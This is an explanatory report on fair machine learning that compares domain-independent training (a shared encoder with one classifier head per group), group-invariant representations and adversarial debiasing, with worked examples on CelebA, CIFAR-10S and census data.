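# Domain-independent training and group-invariant representations for fair machine learning

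## What is a fair representation, and what does domain-independent mean?

Fair machine learning is the study of why predictive models treat groups of people differently and how to train models that do so less. A group is everyone who shares one value of a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Domain-independent training and group-invariant training both pass everyone's data through a common stage of processing before predicting anything. Domain-independent training then gives each group its own classifier, while group-invariant training usually keeps a single classifier and tries to remove all information about the group from the common stage's output. Researchers have used the phrase "domain independent" for both methods.

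### A face classifier and its parts

CelebA is a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with labels for 40 attributes such as smiling, blond hair and "Male". Suppose an engineer uses it to train a neural network to predict whether the person in a photograph is blond. The network's encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called the representation, and its head turns that list into a prediction. In the CelebA experiments in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the list had 2,048 numbers. None of them needs to stand for anything a person could name. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the encoder and head together to make the average error small, without taking groups into account.

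In CelebA's training images, 94% of the blond people are women. *ExMap* (2024) lists 22,880 blond women, 71,629 other women, 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men, so about 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. An encoder that picks up signs of sex therefore gives the head an easy way to guess hair colour. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues gave a standard image network ordinary training on this task. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) identifies that combination as blond men and attributes the low accuracy to the network's use of sex as a clue. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men, so a model could get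 every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point.

CelebA is a convenient example, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that its attribute labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Small differences between methods on CelebA therefore deserve some suspicion.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

Withholding the protected attribute from a model does not make the model fair, because other features can reveal it. Researchers call this redundant encoding, and it can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes it in a "catalog of evils", where the decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. Its examples include redlining, the denial of financial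 services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, and a study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

In *Learning to Ignore*, Boedi and Grabner (2021) predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, once with the gender column and once without it. Accuracy was 85% both times. Deleting the column did not reduce the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions, which was 16 percentage points with the column and 17 without it.

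A photograph has no gender column to delete, and many parts of the image can correlate with gender. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict the gender label of the person in everyday photographs after removing more and more of the image. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, so 50% is chance. On whole images from the COCO dataset, the AUC was 93.4%. It was still 70.8% when a rectangle completely covered the person. Classifiers given only the image's average red, green and blue values reached 58.0%, probably because many of the photographs of men show grassy sports fields.

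Removing stand-ins often discards useful information. Wang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment history lists "nurse". The bank can guess from this that the applicant is a woman, but it also needs the employment history to judge the loan.

Encoders pick up group membership without being trained to. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports tests of five encoders for brain scans, none of them trained to predict sex. A simple classifier using the best encoder's output identified sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two sexes) of 95% on one dataset. This is evidence only that the representation contains information about sex. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), which reports similar findings for sex and age, warns that information in a representation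 need not influence the prediction of anything else.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Whether a model treats groups differently depends on the measure used. The table gives invented results for a blond-hair classifier tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blond, predicted blond | 180 | 16 |
| Blond, predicted not blond | 20 | 24 |
| Not blond, predicted blond | 40 | 24 |
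| Not blond, predicted not blond | 760 | 936 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. Here it is 20% for women and 4% for men, regardless of what the classifier predicts.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. The classifier calls 220 women and 40 men blond, or 22% and 4%, so the gap is 18 percentage points. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero, that is, when P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity as a definition of fairness. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. And a perfect classifier fails it whenever the groups' base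 rates differ. In the table, such a classifier would have a gap of 16 percentage points.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares people with the same true label. It requires equal true positive rates (the share of blond people the classifier correctly calls blond) and equal false positive rates (the share of other people it wrongly calls blond). In the table, the true positive rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%, for women and 16 out of 40, or 40%, for men. The false positive rate is 5% for women and 2.5% for men. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

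Equal error rates means the classifier is wrong equally often in each group. The classifier misses most blond men, but non-blond men are so numerous that it still errs on only 48 men (4.8%), compared with 60 women (6.0%). By this measure it looks nearly fair, and even slightly favorable to men.

Worst-group performance is a model's score on the group where it performs worst. The score depends on how the groups are defined, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the split. If the groups are split by sex alone, women are the worst group, at 94.0% accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues split by both sex and label, which makes blond men the worst group, at 40%.

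### What a fair representation is supposed to do

If the problem starts in the features, one can try to fix it there. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, aimed to remove from the representation whatever identifies a person as a member of the protected group, while keeping as much other information as possible. Later work adopted this aim. They imagined an impartial party who builds the representation and a vendor who sees only that representation and builds a classifier on it.

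Their method places a number of reference points, or prototypes, among the data and describes each person by a set of probabilities, one for each prototype, with nearer prototypes getting higher probabilities. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three costs:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z sums, over the prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities. L_x is the error in reconstructing a person's original data from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting the label. The weights set the trade-off between hiding group membership, preserving the other information in the data, and predicting the label accurately.

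When L_z reaches zero, the average prediction is the same in both groups, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities. More generally, a group-invariant representation has the same distribution in every group, so nobody can infer group membership from it. Any prediction head that uses only this representation therefore satisfies demographic parity, meaning that the share of positive predictions is the same in every group. Those positive predictions may still be more accurate for some groups than for others.

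A different requirement is that the representation have the same distribution in both groups among people who share a label, which leads instead to equalized odds. The two requirements conflict when base rates differ. Suppose blond women and blond men have the same distribution of representations, and so do non-blond women and non-blond men. With the rates in the table, the women's overall distribution is then a mixture of 20% "blond" and 80% "not blond", and the men's is a mixture of 4% and 96%. These mixtures can be the same only if the blond and non-blond distributions are the same, and then no head can predict hair colour from the representation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They also used a method that ignores the task label to remove attributes from the output of four image encoders, using 85 pairs of CelebA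 attributes. For all four encoders, the removed attribute was still detectable among people with the same label.

### How groups became domains, and the two meanings that followed

The term "domain" comes from domain adaptation, in which engineers train a model on one kind of data and want to use it on another. A domain is a subset of data with its own distribution. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) developed theory relating a model's error in the new domain to how much that domain differs from the old one. Ganin and colleagues (2015) turned this theory into a training method for finding features in which the domains are indistinguishable.

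Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, adapted the method to fairness by replacing the domain with sex or race. They remarked that the values of a sensitive variable "can be thought of as different domains" but left the matter for another paper. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) credits them with the connection. In the same month as Edwards and Storkey, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, presented one model for both problems, in which removing a sensitive variable gives "fair representations" and removing a nuisance variable gives "domain adaptation". By 2022 treating groups as domains was routine, and *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) treats men as the source domain and women as the target.

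Protected groups are only loosely analogous to domains. Boedi and Grabner trained a network on handwritten digits and inverted copies of them, with a penalty that pulled the two sets' representations together. Accuracy in detecting whether an image was inverted fell from nearly 100% to 57%, close to chance, while accuracy on the digits rose from 89% to 93%. But every digit occurs equally often in both sets, so knowing whether an image is inverted doesn't help predict the digit. In CelebA, sex does help predict blond hair, and a correlation of this kind is usually the source of the problem in fairness work.

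Boedi and Grabner use "domain independent classifier" for a model whose representation does not reveal the domain. Wang and colleagues instead use "domain-independent training" for training a model with one encoder and a separate head for each domain. Each head learns only from its own domain's images, and the model combines the heads' scores when it predicts. In their usage, the classifiers are independent of one another. From here on, this report uses "domain-independent training" only in Wang and colleagues' sense, and "group-invariant" for a representation that is independent of the group.

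Separate heads do not make the representation group-invariant. Suppose one of the 2,048 numbers is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. During training, the women's head receives only zeros there and the men's head only ones, so the number cannot help either head tell blond people from the rest. This removes the reward for using sex as a clue, but it does not remove the number. Group-invariant training aims to remove such information from the representation, usually with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the representation. An encoder can keep this information even with little or no reward for doing so. Wang and colleagues trained a network on colour images only, and a linear classifier could then use the network's features to tell colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy.

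An invariant representation does not require separate heads, though the two can be combined. Zemel and colleagues gave each group its own way of measuring distance to the prototypes, because good grades might predict success at university in one community while sport might predict it in another. They still trained the representation to hide which group a person belonged to.

### Two kinds of test

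Much of the disagreement over whether these methods work comes from the choice of test data. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) sort the literature by goal. Some researchers want equal rates, such as demographic parity, and accept a loss of accuracy to get them. Others want the best accuracy for every group on test data that resemble the training data. Still others train on data with a known bias and want the best accuracy on data without it.

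A random split of one dataset gives test data like the training data. If most blond people in the training set are women, most in the test set will be too, and a model can use sex to help predict hair colour. To remove this link, researchers have to change the data or how it is weighted. Wang and colleagues built a training set of small images in ten classes, five of them 95% colour and five 95% greyscale, and tested on every test image in both versions. Ordinary training reached 89.0% accuracy on the colour versions, while a network trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0%. For CelebA, they kept the photographs but weighted them so that men and women counted equally among the people with each attribute.

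The same adjustment to the invented table gives each blond man a weight of 3 and each blond woman a weight of 0.6. The classifier's overall true positive rate drops from 82% to 65%, although its predictions are the same. Reweighting the other people too, so that 12% of each sex is blond, lowers average accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5% and shrinks the demographic parity gap from 18 points to about 8. Accuracy falls from 95.2% to 90.6% for men and rises from 94.0% to 94.4% for women, so the classifier is now less accurate for men than for women. The true and false positive rates within each sex don't change, because reweighting changes only the proportion of people with each combination of sex and hair color.

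Neither test is right for every purpose. A disease may really be more common in one group, and Jones and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge whether a model should use such a difference. They criticize much work for not stating this choice and for applying methods designed for one purpose to another.

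## How does a shared encoder with one classifier per group work?

Domain-independent training developed from the simpler idea of training a separate model for each group and using it to make predictions for that group's members. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) called such a set of models a decoupled classifier in their paper *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*.

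### From separate models to a shared encoder

Separate models can succeed where any single model of the same kind fails. Suppose a positive value of some feature always means "yes" in the majority group and always means "no" in the minority group. A linear classifier has to give that feature the same weight for everyone, even if group membership is one of its inputs, so it can't beat chance in both groups at once. Two linear classifiers, one per group, make no mistakes. Dwork and colleagues defined the "cost of coupling" as the largest gap, over all data distributions, between the average loss of the best single classifier and that of the best separate classifiers for each group. They proved that this cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size.

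A decision tree of unlimited size does not have this drawback, because it can branch on the group first and then treat each group separately. A large neural network can do much the same, so the purpose of giving it separate heads is to remove the reward for using the group as a clue, as described earlier.

Separate models each learn from only part of the data. To compensate, Dwork and colleagues also trained each group's model on the other groups' data, but gave those examples a lower weight. In their analysis, the best weight for those examples falls to zero once a group has enough of its own.

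Wang and colleagues took the idea of separate classifiers from this work but dealt with the shortage of data differently. They split only the last layer of the network by group and trained the earlier layers on all the data.

### Training

Their main test used the set of small images described earlier, called CIFAR-10S, in which each class is 95% colour or 95% greyscale. The model has one encoder and two heads, one for colour images and one for greyscale images, and each head has ten outputs. For each training image:

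1. The encoder turns the image into a representation, whichever domain the image comes from.
2. The head for the image's own domain turns the representation into ten scores, one per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The loss is −log p_d(y), where p_d(y) is the probability that the head for domain d gives to the correct class y.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and that one head to reduce the loss. The image has no effect on the other head.

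With N classes and D domains, the model has N × D outputs. Wang and colleagues predicted 39 attributes on CelebA and treated men and women as the two domains, which gives 78 outputs. Each output is a separate yes-or-no prediction, so the model uses a sigmoid, the two-outcome version of softmax, for each one.

Sharing the encoder solves most of the data problem, but each head still trains only on its own group's images. CIFAR-10S has 5,000 training images per class, so the colour head trains on 4,750 images of each mostly-colour class but only 250 of each mostly-grey class. The encoder trains on all 50,000 images. Since the heads contain only about 10,000 of the network's 11.2 million parameters, nearly all of the parameters are trained on the full dataset.

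The heads still perform worse when data are scarce. Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, kept only 5% of CIFAR-10S, which left each head with about 12 images of each of its rare classes. A network trained on greyscale copies of the same images is a useful baseline because it can't learn to associate colour with particular classes. On colour test images, domain-independent training came within 0.6 percentage points of that network when both had the full dataset, but was 6.3 points behind with 5% of the data.

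### Combining the heads

After training, every head can score a new image, and there are several ways to turn these scores into one prediction. In the table, s_d(y) is the score that head d gives to class y, p_d(y) is the corresponding probability, and d* is the image's own group. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' results on CelebA in mean average precision, computed with the weights described earlier. This measure is higher when the model ranks people who have an attribute above people who don't.

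| Rule | The model chooses the class with the largest | CelebA result (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Known group's head | p_d*(y) | 73.8 |
| Maximum | max over d of p_d(y) | 75.4 |
| Sum of probabilities | Σ_d p_d(y) | 76.0 |
| Sum of scores | Σ_d s_d(y) | 76.3 |

Using the known group's head requires knowing the group at prediction time. It also leaves out what the other heads learned, which matters most for classes that are rare in the image's group. The maximum rule uses the most confident head's prediction, but heads trained on different data may not be equally reliable at the same confidence level.

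In probability theory, the proper way to add the heads' probabilities is to weight each head by the probability that the image belongs to its group. If the group is obvious from the image, this is the same as using the known group's head. If it isn't, the model has to estimate the group, and Wang and colleagues warn that the estimate may bring back the correlation they want to remove. The sum in the table therefore has no weights.

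Adding the raw scores worked best on CelebA, but each model was trained only once, so the 0.3-point difference between the two sums means little. The gap between using the known group's head and the other rules is larger, and it also appears on CIFAR-10S, where using the known domain's head gave 88.9% accuracy and summing the scores gave 92.0%.

Summing the scores is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the heads' probabilities. Softmax defines the probability as

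p_d(y) = exp(s_d(y)) / Z_d,

where Z_d is the sum of exp(s_d(y)) over all classes. Taking logarithms and adding over the heads gives

Σ_d log p_d(y) = Σ_d s_d(y) − Σ_d log Z_d.

The last term is the same for every class, so it can't change which class comes first. The class with the largest total score therefore also has the largest product of probabilities, and so the largest geometric mean. With a sigmoid, the score is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so adding scores ranks the classes by the geometric mean of the odds instead.

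### Why adding the scores can cancel a correlation

As an idealised example, suppose a training set has 1,000 cars, 95% of them in colour, and 1,000 cats, 95% of them in grey. The colour head trains on 950 cars and 50 cats. If it learns these proportions correctly, its score for "car" starts out log(95/5) = 2.94 higher than its score for "cat". The grey head starts with the same gap in favour of "cat".

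Now suppose the model receives a colour photograph of a cat, and the shapes in the image favour "cat" by 1.0 in both heads.

| | From the training proportions | From the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour head | car by 2.94 | cat by 1.00 | car by 1.94 |
| Grey head | cat by 2.94 | cat by 1.00 | cat by 3.94 |
| Average | none | cat by 1.00 | cat by 1.00 |

The colour head alone gets the answer wrong, giving "car" a probability of 87%. Averaging the scores cancels the two preferences and leaves only the evidence from the image, which gives "cat" a probability of 73%. Averaging the probabilities also picks "cat", but with a probability of only 55%.

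The preferences cancel because the skews mirror each other. In the invented blond-hair table from the previous section, both groups are instead skewed towards "not blond", since only 20% of women and 4% of men are blond. The women's head therefore starts at log(20/80) = −1.39 and the men's head at log(4/96) = −3.18, where negative numbers favour "not blond". Their average is −2.28. If both heads apply these starting points to every photograph, men and women start from the same average, so neither sex has an advantage. But that average still favours "not blond", somewhat more strongly than the −1.99 that would suit a test in which 12% of each sex is blond.

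An engineer can correct a shared preference like this by changing the score at which the model predicts "blond". Such a preference doesn't affect average precision, which depends only on how the model ranks people.

### One joint classifier and the prior-shift correction

Wang and colleagues compared separate heads with what they call domain discriminative training, in which a single classifier has one output for every combination of class and group. Churamani, Kara and Gunes (2021), in *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias*, give the example of recognising seven facial expressions in people of three races, which requires 7 × 3 = 21 outputs.

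Separate heads for the three races would also have 21 outputs in total, but each head would divide probability among only its own seven expressions. The joint classifier divides probability among all 21 combinations, so it has to learn to distinguish a smiling Asian person from a smiling white person and is penalized for getting the race wrong even if the expression is right. The joint loss therefore rewards the encoder for making the group easy to identify, which the separate losses do not.

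Wang and colleagues' joint classifier drew on *InclusiveFaceNet* (Ryu, Adam and Mitchell, 2017), which gave a face classifier features from a network trained to recognise race or gender. On one dataset, adding race features raised smile detection accuracy from 90.6% to 91.0%. Much of that gain may have come from the network's larger size, since adding the same number of parameters without the race features gave 90.8%.

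A joint classifier also learns how common each combination was in training. To remove this, Wang and colleagues used a prior-shift correction. It assumes that images of a given class and group look the same in training and in use, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change. Then

P_test(y, d | x) ∝ P_train(y, d | x) × P_test(y, d) / P_train(y, d).

If every combination is equally common in the test data, the correction divides each output by that combination's share of the training data. In the car and cat example, colour cars make up 47.5% of the training set and colour cats 2.5%. Dividing by these shares lowers the log-odds of "car" over "cat" by log(47.5/2.5) = 2.94, so a lead of 1.94 for "car" becomes a lead of 1.00 for "cat", as it should.

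Unlike averaging the heads' scores, this correction works even if the skews don't mirror each other. But it requires accurate probabilities and an assumption about the test data. On CIFAR-10S, where the test set matches the assumption exactly, it raised the joint classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%.

The same correction can be applied to separate heads. Wang and colleagues write that they corrected both heads on CIFAR-10S, but their results table lists the sum of uncorrected scores. The correction would not change which class has the highest sum. Every class is common in one domain and rare in the other, to the same degree, so the two corrections add up to the same amount for all ten classes.

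The correction does matter when using only the known domain's head, but even with the correction, that rule reached only 88.9%. A corrected colour head would have been enough in the idealised example. The real colour head had only 250 colour images of each rare class to learn from, and adjusting for frequency can't make up for what it didn't learn. Adding the grey head's scores brings in a classifier trained on 4,750 images of the same class.

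It is less clear whether separate heads beat a joint classifier elsewhere. Churamani and colleagues tested both on about 15,000 photographs of facial expressions, with men and women as the domains. Both designs were about 70% accurate for men, but separate heads were more accurate for women (74.4% against 72.2%), which widened the gap between the sexes. When the researchers added mirror images of the training photographs, separate heads were 1.2 points more accurate for both sexes.

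### Do separate heads make the features invariant?

Some later papers describe domain-independent training as a way of learning group-invariant representations. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *VB-Mitigator*, a software library for comparing bias-reduction methods, write that the separate heads "encourage domain-invariant representations". But the loss they give is only the prediction error from the head for each example's group, averaged over examples, and it has no term that penalises group information in the encoder's output.

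The encoder might still put less emphasis on the group, because training doesn't reward using it as a clue.

Thong and Snoek (2021), in *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*, found some evidence of this. For each class in CIFAR-10S, they took the difference between the average features of the colour images and those of the greyscale images. They then used a statistic called skewness to measure how far a single direction accounted for the variation among the ten differences. Skewness was 2.63 after ordinary training, 1.87 after training with separate heads, and 0.54 when they explicitly removed the main direction from the features.

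Separate heads therefore weakened the trace of colour in the features but did not remove it. Thong and Snoek used their own version of the heads, and they measured invariance only indirectly, through skewness. Skewness describes how concentrated the differences are in one direction, whereas a probe would test how accurately a classifier can tell the domains apart.

Sharing part of a model need not make it treat groups alike. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves this for the reverse design, where each group has its own encoder and all groups share one head. If the components are flexible enough, each encoder can place its group in a separate region of the representation, and the shared head can act as a different classifier in each region.

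Fair predictions don't imply invariant features either. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a single head and a penalty for violating demographic parity. They tested 72 pairs of CelebA attributes, one to predict and one to protect. In 71 of the pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to read from the features. When the networks predicted "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting sex rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. The networks had apparently learned to identify the group so they could adjust their predictions for it.

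*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the penalty also acts only on the classifier's output. A probe identified demographic groups less well from the resulting features than from those of an unpenalised network, but much better than from those of a competing fairness method.

Information about the group can also interfere with how separate heads cancel a correlation. In the blond-hair example, one number in the representation is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. The men's head needs a starting point of −3.18, which it can store in its constant term, in its weight on that number, or in both, because the number is always 1 during its training. If both are initialized at zero and training adjusts them equally, each ends up at −1.59.

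For a photograph of a woman, the number is 0 and the men's head contributes only −1.59. The average starting point is then −1.49 for women and −2.28 for men, so the score for "blond" still starts higher for women. This is again an illustration, and real networks spread such information over many numbers, but it shows that adding the scores reliably removes the correlation only if each head's starting point stays the same for photographs of people from another group.

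### Later variants

Thong and Snoek's own method addresses this by removing the main group direction from the features after training. It also changes the heads so that each one maps the features to 128 numbers and compares them with a learned list for each class, called a label embedding. A closer match gives that class a higher probability, and the model adds the two heads' probabilities.

On CelebA, Thong and Snoek's method had an average demographic parity gap of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for Wang and colleagues' method. Thong and Snoek describe the loss in average precision as small, from 75.4% to 75.3%. But the 75.4% is Wang and colleagues' result with the maximum rule. They got 76.3% by adding scores, and compared with that result the loss is one percentage point.

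A separate head can only learn to distinguish classes that occur in its own group. Thong and Snoek ran into this limit when predicting gender with age as the protected attribute, because one of their training sets contained only women under 30 and men of 40 or over. A head for the younger group would have trained only on women and learned to predict "woman" every time. They therefore trained both heads on every image, which gives up the central feature of the method.

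*Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the groups in the encoder instead of the heads. Its model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them using attention. For each patch, attention computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first patch receives. The model uses different parameters for each group to compute queries, but the same parameters for all groups to compute keys and values. It then blends the result with ordinary attention.

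Their groups are combinations of the protected attribute and the answer, such as men with long hair. The answer is unknown for a new photograph, so a small network trained beforehand predicts which combination it belongs to. The model thus chooses its query parameters using an early prediction of the answer, which makes it more like the joint classifier than Wang and colleagues' heads.

Some combinations of group and answer are rare, so during training the researchers randomly moved 5% of the images from larger groups to smaller ones with the same answer. Raising the share to 50% reduced accuracy on hair colour in CelebA from 92.3% to 81.3%.

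On the same task, group attention reduced the average gap between men's and women's true and false positive rates from 27.6 to 18.8 percentage points and raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.7%. The full method, which also suppresses regions of the image that reveal sex, reduced the gap to 11.7 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from this suppression rather than from the separate parameters.

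Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, trained the encoder to make groups easy to tell apart, which is the opposite of invariance. They then trained a head for each group. Their system uses a group's head only if it does well enough on held-out data, and otherwise uses an ordinary model for that group.

Tan and colleagues also tested separate heads on features from ordinary training, using the known group's head each time. On a skin-disease dataset with unequal age groups, the worst group's AUC was 75.1% with ordinary training, 73.7% with the separate heads alone and 76.0% with the full method. On a glaucoma dataset with nearly equal numbers of men and women, the separate heads alone did best, at 84.2%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary training and 81.2% for the full method. They attribute the difference between the datasets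 to the balance of the groups, which is consistent with the shortage of data for training separate heads.

The method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains a small network to assign each person to one of several simple classifiers, without using demographic groups. It trains the network and classifiers together, aiming for each person's assigned classifier to serve them at least as well as the alternatives. The resulting groups therefore need not correspond to sex, race or any other protected attribute.

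## How does adversarial debiasing hide the group?

Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder and head together with an adversary, a network that learns to predict the group from the representation. The encoder learns to make that prediction fail. When training ends, the engineer discards the adversary and keeps an ordinary model with a single head.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

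min over encoder and head, max over adversary: L_task − λ·L_adv

L_task is the head's loss, L_adv is the adversary's loss, and λ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The adversary affects only L_adv, so it maximises the whole expression by minimising its own loss. The encoder affects both terms. It can lower the total by reducing the head's loss or by increasing the adversary's, and λ sets the weight of the adversary's loss relative to the head's.

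Without L_task, the problem has a useless solution. Edwards and Storkey point out that an encoder hides the group perfectly if it outputs the same numbers for everyone.

### One training step with gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to train all three networks together, the gradient reversal layer. A gradient shows how fast a loss changes as each weight in a network changes, and training normally moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. One step goes as follows:

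1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into representations.
2. The head predicts hair colour from them, which gives L_task, and the adversary predicts sex, which gives L_adv.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the head to lower L_task and the adversary to lower L_adv.
4. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by −λ. The encoder therefore moves in a direction that trades a lower L_task against a higher L_adv.

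With step size μ, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ·(∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_adv/∂θ).

Suppose raising one encoder weight makes signs of sex more visible, which helps both the head and the adversary. The gradient of L_task for that weight is −0.3 and the gradient of L_adv is −0.5. Training on L_task alone would raise the weight. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the step lowers it. With λ = 0.2, the combined gradient is −0.2, so the weight still goes up. At λ = 0.6, the two terms cancel and the weight stays the same.

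Implementations differ in where they put λ. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses a layer that multiplies gradients by −1 and puts λ in front of the adversary's loss. A small λ then slows the adversary's learning and weakens its effect on the encoder.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes gradient reversal as performing the inner maximisation implicitly, without alternating steps. This is convenient, but the adversary takes only one step per batch and may lag behind the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum each time, so they alternated single steps instead.

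### Uniform confusion

Adversarial debiasing aims to make the adversary uncertain about the group, but gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the adversary wrong. If the adversary is confidently wrong about everyone, the representation still reveals the group, because anyone can reverse the adversary's answers.

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, replaced the reversed loss with a confusion loss, which is smallest when the adversary gives every group the same probability. For K groups it is

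L_conf = −(1/K)·Σ_k log p_k,

where p_k is the adversary's probability for group k. The table compares what the encoder minimises under each method when there are two groups.

| Adversary's probability for the true group | Reversed loss | Confusion loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.20 |

The reversed loss keeps falling as the adversary's predictions become more wrong, while the confusion loss is lowest when the adversary gives each of two groups a probability of 0.5. This even split is the right target only if the groups count equally. If 90% of the people are men, an adversary with no information about a person's gender should give "man" a probability of 90%. Alvi and colleagues corrected for such imbalances by giving rarer classes more weight.

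The method trains the adversary until it stops improving, then updates the encoder and head to minimise L_task + 0.1·L_conf, and repeats these two steps. The adversary can learn from a separate dataset, so the photographs with age labels don't also need ancestry labels. The method can also use several adversaries at once, each for a different attribute.

In one test, Alvi and colleagues trained a gender classifier only on photographs of young women and older men. On test photographs with equal numbers of men and women at each age, the classifier was 70% accurate with ordinary training and 86% accurate when trained to hide age. On photographs of older women and young men, the figures were 62% and 82%. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which applied such methods to melanoma images, also describes a hybrid that combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

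### Gradient projection

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's output instead of its representation. They also changed the update. A step that improves the prediction may help the adversary at the same time, and subtracting a multiple of the adversary's gradient may not be enough to prevent this. They therefore first remove the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient:

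∇L_task − proj(∇L_task onto ∇L_adv) − α·∇L_adv

Here α plays the role of λ. Suppose a model has two weights, a task gradient of (1, 1), an adversary gradient of (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the combined gradient is (0.5, 1). Moving against it lowers the adversary's loss, but the engineer wants to raise that loss. The projection removes (1, 0), leaving (−0.5, 1). Moving against that gradient raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the task loss.

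Zhang and colleagues tested a simple model on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They aimed for equalized odds. The percentages below follow from their published counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True positive rate | 55.1 | 55.4 | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| False positive rate | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
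| Accuracy | 92.9 | 89.4 | 82.6 | 82.1 |

The rates became nearly equal, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the true positive rates converged because the model missed more high-earning men, while the rate for women barely rose. Accuracy fell for both sexes, with most of the loss among women.

### What the encoder minimises

A perfect adversary gives the correct probability of each group for every representation. Zhang and colleagues show that such an adversary's average loss equals the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing the adversary's input. If A is the group and R is the representation, this is H(A | R). The mutual information between them is

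I(A; R) = H(A) − H(A | R),

the amount by which seeing R reduces uncertainty about A. The encoder can't change H(A), because that depends only on the sizes of the groups. Raising a perfect adversary's loss is therefore the same as lowering the mutual information, and the encoder and head are minimising L_task + λ·I(A; R), apart from a constant.

Suppose the representation is a single bit, which is 1 for 80% of women and 20% of men, and there are equally many of each. Before seeing the bit, an observer has one full bit of uncertainty about a person's sex. The best guess after seeing it is "woman" for 1 and "man" for 0, which is right 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

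−0.8·log₂ 0.8 − 0.2·log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits,

so the bit carries 0.28 bits about sex.

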